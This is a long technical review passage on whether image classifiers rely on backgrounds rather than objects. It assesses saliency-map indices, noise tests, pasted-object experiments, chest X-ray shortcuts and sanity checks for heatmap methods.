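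Suppose a network treated object and background alike, so that the 196 influences were random positive numbers unrelated to position. The probability that the highest one fell outside the box would then equal the background's share of the tokens. M-TSI would therefore exceed 1 in 90% of images with an object of 20 tokens and 29% of images with an object of 140, although the network relied on the background equally in both.

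A-TSI has no such tendency, and on correctly classified images it moved in the opposite direction, rising from 0.37 for the smallest objects to 0.64 for the largest with the supervised network. A large object may have many tokens that each matter little, especially if they share evidence. The two indices therefore give conflicting evidence about whether classifiers rely more on the background when objects are small.

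Shuffling each map's values among its tokens and recalculating M-TSI would show how much of the increase is due to the number of tokens. This problem does not affect the comparison between DINO and the other two networks, because the objects were the same size for all three.

The indices also varied with confidence. Among images that at least one network misclassified, the supervised network's average M-TSI was 1.13 when its confidence was below 25%, 0.77 at 50–75%, and 0.87 above 75%. Kang and colleagues conclude that uncertain networks rely more on features outside the object. Low confidence could also inflate the ratio directly, because the index divides by the influences inside the box, which may then be close to zero.

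### What caused the high scores

In all three networks, the classes with the highest average M-TSI on correctly classified images were space bar, ping-pong ball and puck. The supervised network's score for space bar was 4.99. After looking through several hundred images with high scores, Kang and colleagues identified four common causes:

- **Poor boxes.** Some boxes miss part of the object or enclose something else. In one picture of a rapeseed field, the box covers only a few plants, while in another it covers the whole field.
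- **Secondary objects.** Sports photographs often include people, whose bodies, uniforms or helmets influence the prediction more than the labelled object does.
- **Tiny objects.** Some balls occupy a single token, which leaves the network little to recognise them by.
- **Similar classes.** Images labelled "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" can be nearly identical, including their backgrounds.

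These causes do not all imply the same fault in the classifier. A network that uses the rapeseed outside a badly drawn box is still using the labelled plant. A network that recognises a space bar from the surrounding keys depends on context, but that context is almost always present. Relying on the players around a ball is closer to the usual idea of a spurious correlation, because the ball could easily appear without them. In other images, the influential tokens lay on watermarks, which have nothing to do with the object.

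Kang and colleagues therefore say that the indices measure reliance on anything outside the annotated region and are only a proxy for spurious reliance. They also recalculated the scores for the 12,419 images that had exact outlines, and most changed by less than 0.05. M-TSI tended to rise because a tight outline can exclude an influential token at the object's edge, while A-TSI tended to fall because the average inside the outline included less background.

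### Checking the scores

A high background share can mean either that the classifier used the background or that the heatmap put evidence from the object in the wrong place. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that an object mask can't distinguish these cases, because it marks where the object is, not which regions the classifier used.

That paper therefore introduces a dataset in which the background carries no information about the label. The images show circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, with the same mix of scenes for all six classes. The classifiers reached about 99% accuracy on new scenes, so the paper treats any attribution to the background as an error in the map. This seems a little too strict for pixels right beside a shape, because a filled circle's outline is visible only by contrast with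 its surroundings.

For ImageNet, Kang and colleagues had no such ground truth, so they compared their indices with a noise test. They added random noise to either the object or the background and divided the loss of confidence from background noise by the loss from object noise. On 4,375 images, they checked whether this ratio and each index fell on the same side of 1. A-TSI agreed with the ratio on 59.5% of images for the supervised network, 79.5% for DINO and 65.8% for MAE, and the M-TSI figures were similar.

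This is weak support because two unrelated tests can often agree. If each independently placed 80% of images at or below 1, they would agree on 68% of all images.

The scores also depend strongly on the type of heatmap. When Kang and colleagues calculated A-TSI from Grad-CAM maps instead of token deletion, the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.01 and 0.08. For M-TSI, the coefficients were between 0.10 and 0.33. Scores from attribution maps and removal maps are therefore not interchangeable, even when the formula and the boxes are the same.

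### Whether reliance on the background is a fault

Even an accurate measurement doesn't show whether the classifier should use the background less. Sielemann and colleagues tested the common assumption that a classifier that works well relies mainly on the object. They generated six datasets of German traffic signs, each with 82 types of sign, 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images. Three datasets showed each sign in its most likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in nature or a warning about children in a town. The other three used random surroundings. Within each group of three, the datasets differed only in their variation in camera angle.

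They trained a ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and computed pixel ratios from Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP heatmaps. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by hiding random sets of squares in the image. All the heatmaps came from 16,400 test images that show objects from the front in likely surroundings.

Training with likely surroundings lowered the pixel ratio, which means more weight on the background, in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM. The largest drop with Kernel SHAP was only about 0.026. Switching the heatmap method changed the ratio much more. A ResNet-50 trained with random surroundings had a ratio of 0.74 with Kernel SHAP and 0.92 with Grad-CAM.

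The choice of classes also affected the ratios more than the surroundings did. When Sielemann and colleagues trained further networks on only circular, only triangular or only rectangular signs, the Kernel SHAP ratios were 0.027 to 0.080 higher than for networks trained on all the signs. They argue that a network distinguishing between shapes needs the edge between sign and surroundings, so pixels just outside the sign help it identify the shape. The edge is less useful when every sign has the same shape. The single-shape networks also had only 25 classes, which may account for part of the rise.

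If this explanation is right, some of the "background" evidence was about the object's shape, and a high background share did not indicate poor training. Sielemann and colleagues therefore agree with Janouskova and colleagues that relying on the background is not inherently a fault, and they support this view with accuracy figures. On test images with likely surroundings, the networks trained with the same correlation were consistently more accurate, though by at most 0.04 percentage points.

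On test images with random surroundings, though, the networks trained with the correlation were less accurate in every comparison, by up to 0.08 points. Both effects are tiny because the task was easy. Every network scored above 99%, and the random surroundings came from the same two kinds of scene as the likely ones. The experiment shows that a classifier can give the background more weight with little loss of accuracy, but not that the loss would stay small in unfamiliar places or with objects that are harder to recognise.

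*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) measured a network's accuracy on radar images of vehicles, without using heatmaps. With the vehicles removed, the network still labelled 75.6% of images correctly in the scenes it had been trained on, but only 6.9% in new scenes. Removing the background instead raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, to 30.8%, so the background there had been causing errors.

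## What heatmaps have shown on images unlike the training data

Heatmaps have revealed several classifiers that relied on snow, captions or scenery instead of the object. However, most of these studies include maps for only a few selected pictures. Changing the suspected cue and measuring the effect, ideally on a whole test set, provides stronger evidence.

### Snow and a photographer's tag

Ribeiro and colleagues built their wolf and husky classifier, described earlier, to find out whether heatmaps help people notice a bad classifier. They trained a linear model on 20 photographs, using features from a network already trained on ImageNet. On 60 other photographs, the model's label depended on whether the picture had snow or a light area at the bottom.

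They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME maps of the same ten pictures, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some students may have noticed the snow just from seeing the pictures again, because the study had no comparison group that looked a second time without maps. Snow is also an easy cue to spot because it fills a large area and has a familiar name.

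In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a cue that nobody had planted in an older type of classifier, without a deep network, trained on the PASCAL VOC photograph collection. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The classifier's LRP maps for "horse" put much of the relevance on a photographer's tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier stopped predicting "horse" when they removed the tag from a horse photograph, and predicted "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car. These edits confirmed the maps, at least for the pictures they changed.

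Finding the tag this way depends on someone opening the right picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and split this network of links into groups that have few links between them.
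4. Look at a few images from each group.

For horses, the relevance was on the horse and rider in some groups, on the tag in others, and on hurdles in others. The tag was easy to group because it always appeared near the edge of the picture. A cue that moves around the image, such as a bird feeder, would probably be harder to find, because SpRAy compares heatmaps location by location. SpRAy also can't determine whether a cue is spurious, so a person has to judge each group and then test it.

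### Adding noise to the object or the background

Object masks let researchers test thousands of images without looking at each map. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues built RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as bird, ship and truck. It includes object masks and marks 18 attributes, such as beaks and wheels. They fitted new output layers to pretrained networks, then added random noise to either the object or the background in the images.

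If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā their average, the *relative foreground sensitivity* is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. For example, accuracies of 90% and 70% average 80%, and the largest gap with that average is between 100% and 60%, so the RFS is 20/40, or 0.5. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowered accuracy more.

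Moayeri and colleagues tested each network on about 5,000 test images at seven noise levels, with ten repeats at each level, or about 350,000 trials per network. On average, noise on the object did more damage than noise on the background, but for ships and birds the reverse was often true.

*Adversarial training*, which trains a network on images altered to cause errors, produced the lowest RFS among the ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on backgrounds. The result surprised them because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater vulnerability to such altered images.

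A low RFS does not by itself prove that a network is more sensitive to the background. In an invented example, one network scores 80% with background noise and 40% with object noise, for an RFS of 0.5, while another scores 80% and 70%, for an RFS of 0.2. Background noise harms both equally. The second has a lower RFS only because it tolerates object noise better. The safer reading is that adversarially trained ResNets were more sensitive to the background *relative to the object*. Both accuracies should be reported alongside the score.

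Networks trained to match pairs of images, or images with captions, also tended to have a lower RFS than those trained on labels. The score rose with the noise level in transformers but stayed about the same in ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift their attention away from corrupted regions. This is plausible, but they measured accuracy rather than attention.

Equal noise per pixel puts more total noise on the larger region, so Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with equal total noise in both regions and got similar results. They also sorted images by how well the heatmaps matched the object masks. This helped them find background features that the networks used, but the heatmaps alone did not show the differences between networks that they found with the noise test.

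Two related datasets focus on the features behind such errors. For Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi labelled individual features inside a network as "core" or "spurious" and used the features' activation maps as soft masks for ImageNet pictures. This method covers far more images than people could outline by hand, but any fault in the maps carries over to the masks. Moayeri and others built Hard ImageNet, which has object masks for 15 classes with strong background cues. They attribute the strength of these cues to the objects being small and off-centre.

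### Small objects and objects in the corner

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, changed the size and position of objects. They begin with Grad-CAM maps of four selected pictures. A ConvNeXt labelled a tench correctly when it was in the centre of a picture but called it "zucchini" when it was elsewhere. It labelled a goldfish correctly at 112 pixels wide but called it "sea lion" at 84 pixels.

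To test a full range of classes, they cut out the contents of ImageNet's object boxes and used an inpainter to fill the holes. They then resized each cutout and pasted it onto either its own filled-in background or one from another class. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scored 76.13% on ordinary ImageNet images.

| Box width, in a 224-pixel image | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
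|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 38.62% | 32.53% | 8.71% | 7.03% |
| 84 pixels | 56.46% | 52.47% | 28.44% | 27.37% |
| 112 pixels | 65.87% | 64.16% | 46.58% | 46.57% |

For centred objects, changing the background led to a loss of 19 points when the box was 112 pixels wide and 30 points when it was 56. Size also mattered when the background stayed the same, presumably because smaller objects show less detail. The M-TSI formula itself could explain why small objects had higher M-TSI scores, but it cannot explain why changing the background led to a larger loss for them. That loss still combines two effects, since the new background removes helpful evidence and may add misleading evidence.

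Moving the object to the corner lowered this network's accuracy by at most about 6 points, so the tench it misclassified as a zucchini is not a typical case. Position mattered more for a ResNet-50 trained with stronger *data augmentation*, which randomly alters the training images. On other backgrounds, its accuracy was 9 to 13 points lower with the object in the corner than in the centre. Its accuracy on small objects in the corner was only 4.49%, lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's, although it was more accurate than that network on unaltered ImageNet.

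These figures may understate the effect of the scene because each pasted box carries some of the original background with the object. Fatima and colleagues also tried cutting along the objects' outlines, but chose boxes because some of the outlines were poor.

They also checked whether the pattern holds between classes in ordinary photographs. For each class, they measured how often the ConvNeXt still gave the correct label after an inpainter removed the object. This accuracy tended to be higher in classes with small or off-centre objects, but the correlation was weak, and some classes may simply have more distinctive scenes.

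### Diffusion classifiers and reconstruction error

A *diffusion model* generates pictures by removing noise step by step, guided by a text description. It can also classify a picture, by testing which description best helps it remove noise from that picture. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) studied this method with Stable Diffusion 2, an open image generator. The procedure compresses the image, adds random noise ε at noise level t, and has the network predict that noise from the noisy image z_t and a caption c. The error for the caption is

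E(c) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − predicted noise(z_t, t, c)‖²

The caption with the lowest error gives the label. Fathi and colleagues compared this classifier with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder. They used 20 ImageNet classes, chosen for image quality, and about 525 images for each type of background.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
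| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Regenerated from the class name | 96.95% | 99.62% |
| Regenerated from an automatic caption | 84.95% | 94.48% |
| Altered to conflict in colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Altered to conflict in texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |
| Removed | 81.30% | 97.14% |

The conflicting backgrounds lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 14.7 and 19.1 points. Fathi and colleagues put OpenCLIP's losses at about 2 points in their summary, but their results show losses of 5.5 and 7.4 points.

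The contrast also depends on whether one compares percentage points or ratios. With conflicting textures, the diffusion classifier's error rate rose by more points, from 8.6% to 27.6%, but OpenCLIP's rose by a larger factor, roughly quadrupling from 2.5% to 9.9% while the diffusion classifier's tripled. The difference is clearer when the background is removed, which lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 10 points and OpenCLIP's by less than half a point. Part of the 10-point drop may reflect missingness bias, because an isolated object is unusual input for a model trained to generate whole scenes.

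To make a heatmap, Fathi and colleagues remove noise for one step under a given caption, convert the result back to pixels, and subtract the original image. Their example maps show large errors in the background. The ratio of error on the object to error in the background was between 0.40 and 0.50 with the original and regenerated backgrounds, and between 0.25 and 0.35 with the conflicting ones. They take this as evidence that the background dominates the decision.

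This does not follow, because the label depends on the *difference* in error between captions. In the invented example below, the background produces most of the error but does not affect the label.

| Caption | Error on the object | Error in the background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a cat" | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| "a dog" | 3 | 8 | 11 |

The classifier chooses "a cat" entirely because of the object, although the object-to-background ratio for that caption is only 0.25. Some backgrounds are probably hard to reconstruct under any caption. Subtracting one caption's error map from another's would remove the error they share, as ContrastiveCAMs do for class maps. Here the accuracy tests, not the heatmaps, show that the background affects the label.

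Fathi and colleagues give a plausible reason why backgrounds could matter so much. The total error covers all pixels, so a small difference over a large background can outweigh a larger difference on a small object. Global average pooling has the same weakness. Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator, showed a similar drop with conflicting textures, from 42.10% to 26.67%, though it started as a much weaker classifier.

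### Objects in increasingly unlikely scenes

Most background tests compare a familiar scene with an unfamiliar one. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the mismatch by degrees. They took the list of output-layer weights for each ImageNet class and measured how much the directions of these lists differ between classes. For classes i and j with weights uᵢ and uⱼ,

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

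Bersch and colleagues standardised these distances and averaged them over ten classifiers. This gave each background a ranking of the classes, from most to least similar to its original object. They then pasted objects from across the ranking onto 260 backgrounds, producing 953,862 images, and tested 35 classifiers.

Every classifier became less accurate as the distance grew, with total drops of about 9 to 19 points and an average of 14.5. Adjusting for the placement and size of objects and for the difficulty of particular cutouts and backgrounds reduced the average drop to 9.9 points. The unevenness of the pasted edges explained almost none of the remainder.

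The smooth decline is an average. On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance. Nature scenes mostly showed a decline, while scenes with people or buildings more often showed a rise. When Bersch and colleagues instead ranked classes by a separate network's measure of how similar their photographs were, accuracy first fell, then recovered, and ended about 2 points above its starting value. The finding therefore applies to distance based on how classifiers separate classes, but not to every sense in which an object might seem out of place.

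To see where recognition failed, they made maps of local predictions for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 75,000 of the composites. They applied the output layer to each of the 196 image tokens and coloured it by

pull = D(predicted class, background's class) − D(predicted class, object's class)

A positive value means that the token's label is closer to the object's class than to the class the background came from. Bersch and colleagues published maps of three examples but counted labels over the whole sample. The transformer classified 57.2% of the composites correctly. In another 14.1%, it mislabeled the image even though at least 20 tokens had exactly the right label. They call these cases "found but lost".

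This test is much stricter than requiring a single correct cell, as in Karjauv's ImageNet-A results, so chance matches are not a serious concern. In 98.7% of the found-but-lost cases, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for the image. But these cases make up only about a third of the errors. In the other two thirds, few or no tokens had the correct label, so combining the tokens better would probably not have been enough to correct the prediction.

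In the found-but-lost cases, the class token that determines the label moved towards the object's class until the second-to-last layer, then away from it in the last layer. Bersch and colleagues interpret this as a failure to combine the evidence. Part of the reversal may arise because they included only images whose final label was wrong.

They then tested whether they could recover the lost labels. Their rule swaps the two highest-scoring classes when the gap between their logits is small, the tokens supporting the second class lie closer together, and the classes are far apart by the distance measure. This corrected the predictions for 4,705 images and made 456 correct predictions wrong, raising accuracy by 5.7 points. They chose the thresholds on the same images, so the gain on new ones could be smaller. With the same thresholds, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

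The rule also suits this dataset especially well. Every correct label belongs to an object pasted into one part of the picture, while the evidence for the background's class can lie anywhere around it, so favouring tightly grouped tokens tends to favour the object. In ordinary photographs, where the object may fill the frame, this could make the results worse. Bersch and colleagues present the rule as a diagnostic tool and say it doesn't establish what causes these errors.

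### Images of no known class

When none of the available labels fits an image, accuracy can't show whether the background misled the classifier. Researchers instead give each image a familiarity score and reject images that score below a threshold. A common measure of failure, FPR95, is the percentage of unknown-class images that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of known-class images pass.

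In Ming and colleagues' experiment, a waterbird classifier treated water scenes without birds like its training images. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found signs of the same problem in heatmaps of feature activation, which show how strongly the network responds at each location. In a few selected pictures, branches and flowers around birds and butterflies produced strong responses, as did similar plants in pictures with no known object.

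Ye and colleagues then trained the network further to weaken its background features. They had no object masks, so they applied the output layer to each cell and treated a cell as background if its probability for the true class was very low (below 1% on ImageNet images). For each such cell, with features zⱼ, they added the penalty

max(‖zⱼ‖ − μ, 0)

which discourages features stronger than a chosen limit μ. They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested the network on four sets of unknown-class images. The table compares FPR95 with and without the extra training, using the same scoring method. Lower is better.

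| Unknown-class images | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 30.60% | 34.62% |
| SUN (scenes) | 47.55% | 25.93% |
| Places (scenes) | 47.21% | 36.80% |
| Textures | 50.89% | 29.98% |
| Average | 44.06% | 31.83% |

The large improvement on scenes fits the idea that familiar backgrounds had made these images look familiar. But Textures improved by 21 points, about as much as SUN, although close-ups of surfaces have little in common with the backgrounds of animal photographs. The penalty may therefore weaken responses to unfamiliar content in general. It may also have acted on objects as well as backgrounds, because low-probability cells can easily lie on the object, as Karjauv's results suggest. The benchmark shows that the training helps, but only partly confirms the explanation that the maps suggested.

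De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Equal*, map the familiarity score itself. They move a 224-pixel window across the image in steps of 24 pixels and have CLIP score each crop. If s is a crop's score and τ the threshold that 95% of known-class images pass, the value on the map is

(s − τ) / Z

where Z rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. They average the values where crops overlap and blur the map slightly. Red regions look familiar, and blue regions do not.

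Voyager uses a small extra network to choose which of CLIP's layers to use for each image. Its heatmaps were compared with those of two older methods, one that uses only the last layer and another, MoD, that uses a fixed combination of layers. In the selected examples, the older methods accepted unknown-class images because patches of plants or texture looked familiar, while Voyager rejected them.

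Voyager also had the lowest average FPR95 across four whole benchmarks, at 18.86%, compared with 30.70% for MoD. On the Textures benchmark, however, MoD did slightly better (25.51% against 27.96%). The texture pictures are misleading on this point because De la Jara and colleagues chose cases where Voyager succeeded and the older methods failed.

These maps also can't show how much each region contributed to the full image's score, because CLIP receives every crop as a separate picture. The threshold comes from whole images, which usually contain more context than a crop. Covering the red patches and scoring the full image again would show whether they caused the error.

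*Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* trains a network to produce the heatmap directly. The target heatmap is all zeros for an image from a known class. For an out-of-distribution image, it is the difference between that image and the most similar known image. The network's heatmap marks what is unfamiliar by this definition, so it can help detect out-of-distribution images, but it does not explain what another classifier relied on.

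### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In medical images, the misleading "background" may be a sign of where the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems (*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, 2018). The network's *AUC* is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than one without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but fell to 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

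Pneumonia appeared in 34% of X-rays from one of the two training hospitals and about 1% from the other. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly from the image. Averaged over a sample of X-rays, its heatmaps were strongest in the corners, and in individual images they highlighted the metal markers that technicians place there.

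Zech and colleagues tested whether information identifying the hospital could harm the diagnosis by varying how common pneumonia was in the training X-rays from each of two hospitals. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one as at the other, the network did better on new X-rays from those hospitals than it had with equal rates, but not on X-rays from a third hospital. This supports the claim that networks can use the hospital as a cue for the disease. It doesn't show that they recognise the hospital by the marker, because other parts of the image also identified it.

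DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined COVID-19 classifiers in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. In one of their training sets, the X-rays of patients with and without the disease came from different collections, so a classifier could use any visible difference between the collections to predict the diagnosis. The classifiers were nearly perfect on new images from the same sources, but their AUC fell to about 0.7 to 0.8 on images from elsewhere.

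The attribution maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also text markers and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues tested these cues in two ways. First, they trained a generative network to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into ones that looked positive, and the reverse. The network changed the markers and the brightness near the edges, among other things, so these differed between the collections and a classifier could use them. Second, to check whether the classifier did use the markers, they swapped them between X-rays and measured the change in its output.

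Even so, markers and edges may account for only part of the drop in accuracy at other hospitals, where the patients, equipment and severity of disease may also differ, so removing every marker might not restore it. A classifier whose heatmap stays within the lungs can still lose accuracy, because the scanner and its settings affect contrast inside the lungs too. Bassi and colleagues later trained X-ray classifiers to ignore the area outside the lungs, which removes cues from markers and edges but not from contrast inside the lungs.

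## When a heatmap gives the wrong account of a classifier

DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between X-rays because a heatmap that highlights a marker does not prove that the classifier uses it. Some heatmaps depend more on the picture than on the classifier. Others describe the classifier correctly, but readers draw unsupported conclusions from them.

### Maps that survive random weights

If a heatmap describes what a classifier has learned, it should change when the classifier's weights are randomised. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by randomising a network's layers one after another, starting at the output, and making a new map of the same picture after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised the labels of over 95% of the training images. Such a network can only guess on new images,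 so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, which can draw a convincing outline around a bird without a classifier.

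In the integrated gradients heatmap for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. But the ranking of pixels by signed value lost its correlation with the original ranking almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, trace the outline that remains after a model's weights are randomised to the step that multiplies gradients by the input. Suppose the baseline is black, a pixel on a white bird has the value 0.9, and a pixel in dark water has the value 0.1. Average gradients of 2 and −3 give attributions of 1.8 and −0.3. If randomising the weights changes the gradients to −2 and 3, the attributions become −1.8 and 0.3. The two maps are identical when they show absolute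 values, even though every sign has reversed.

In *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly had made a related objection to an early version of the tests. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that integrated gradients pass the test with random weights if the maps keep their signs. Anyone studying backgrounds needs to keep the signs anyway.

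### Disputes over the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of pictures can make a sound method fail a sanity check. If a photograph contains one centred object, a random network and a trained one may both respond mostly to that object, so it would be reasonable for their maps to be similar.

They therefore built tasks in which a correct map for a trained network had to differ from the map for a random one. In one task, each image combined two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the random one. So the method can reflect what a network has learned, at least in some tasks. This weakens the case for rejecting it outright, but a few examples don't show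 that its maps are reliable on ordinary photographs.

Binder and colleagues found that the test also rewards noise. Researchers often compare maps by *structural similarity* (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. For matching patches A and B, one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method outputs random noise, the covariance is about zero, so the similarity is close to zero too. A random number generator would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

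Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network intact. In a ResNet-34, some connections copy features past the randomised layer, and the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values when a single layer was randomised. A faithful map should therefore stay similar. Strong features in the lower layers also tend to dominate after randomisation. Binder and colleagues proved a bound for two groups with the same number of features, where every feature in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Under random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger contribution.

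They also ranked image patches by each method's map and replaced the top 30 with blurred copies. Blurring the patches chosen by guided backpropagation lowered the prediction more than blurring those chosen by plain or integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomisation test. This doesn't settle which method is better, because blurring leaves some evidence in place and an edge detector might also do well on photographs where the object has the sharpest edges.

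The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares 28 pairs of maps from before and after randomising a whole vision transformer. For RISE, a cosine similarity of 0.999 suggests that the maps hardly changed, but the rank correlation was −0.076 and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 9.6%, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity was probably high because every pixel's value in a RISE map includes the same average probability.

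Researchers can also modify a method to pass the randomisation tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares each pixel's heatmap values across all labels and sets irrelevant ones to zero, after which LRP and gradient-times-input maps pass. Comparing labels also makes sense because the map for one logit can change while every class probability stays the same. Still, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, and Binder and colleagues would use them only as a yes-or-no check. A map that changes with the weights may still divide the evidence wrongly between the bird and the water.

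### Planted cues and the people looking for them

Planting a cue in the training images gives researchers a better idea of what a correct map should highlight. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in the training set onto sky and every dog onto bamboo forest. The trained network gave 97% of test scenes with no animal the label that matched their background, so it had learned the cue.

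Fifteen methods produced maps of 190 images. Compared with an ideal map that lies entirely on the background, 13 methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70, while the other two scored below 0.08. A second reference weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene. With this reference, all the scores were between 0.78 and 0.98. VarGrad scored highest, though it had scored only 0.075 against the ideal map. High scores are much easier to get in the second comparison because the reference is partly based on the method's own output. They show that adding the animal changed the map little, but not that the map was right.

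In a separate study, 54 people rated whether a company should sell each of several dog-breed classifiers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They saw each classifier's predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap. The median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds when the heatmaps used either plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The median was 3 for both classifiers when the heatmaps used integrated gradients.

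Most participants noticed that the background-reliant classifier's maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some still recommended it. Participants more firmly rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because of its predictions. Judging a classifier by its predictions is risky when it relies on backgrounds, because those predictions can look excellent until the backgrounds change.

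The participants in that study could see the planted background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when users don't know which cue to look for. They linked one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They called a classifier "spurious" if adding the cue moved more than 85% of images from other predicted classes into the linked class, and "normal" if this happened to fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

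They then made three comparisons:

- **Known cue:** the spurious classifier's map of an image with the cue, against an ideal map that marks only the cue.
- **Unknown cue:** the two classifiers' maps of an image without the cue. If these look alike, the user gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** the two classifiers' maps of an image with the cue. If these look alike, the normal classifier also appears to rely on it.

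Attribution maps could reveal a known tag or stripe but did worse with blur. When the cue was unknown, none of the methods conclusively identified the faulty classifier. The maps also tended to highlight cues that the normal classifier did not depend on.

Heatmaps can fail to reveal unknown cues partly because people inspect images that don't contain them. An attribution map assigns numbers to what is in an image, so a map of an untagged X-ray can hardly point to a tag. A search through all the maps, as in Lapuschkin and colleagues' spectral relevance analysis, would include tagged images if the dataset contained them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022) has a more hopeful title and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation when the cue is unknown.

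Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only predictions. No explanation helped people who hadn't been told about possible cues. Among those who had, only *concept activation* helped, and only with visible cues. This method measures how much a prediction depends on a feature the user defines.

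This seems to conflict with Ribeiro and colleagues' snow study, but many of their students suspected that the classifier was using the snow before they saw a map. Maps may work well for confirming a suspicion but poorly for forming one.

### Regions that help without predicting the label

Even a perfectly accurate map can highlight a region that has no relation to the label. Suppose the brightness of a bird's region is x₁ = s + n, where s is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and n is the effect of that day's light. A patch of sky has brightness x₂ = n. The light is unrelated to the type of bird, so the sky alone can't predict the label. The best classifier still uses it, because

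x₁ − x₂ = (s + n) − n = s

If n follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, the sign of x₁ alone gives the correct label 63% of the time. The sky alone is correct 50% of the time, and the difference is correct 100% of the time. The sky is a *suppressor variable*, which improves a prediction by removing noise from another variable.

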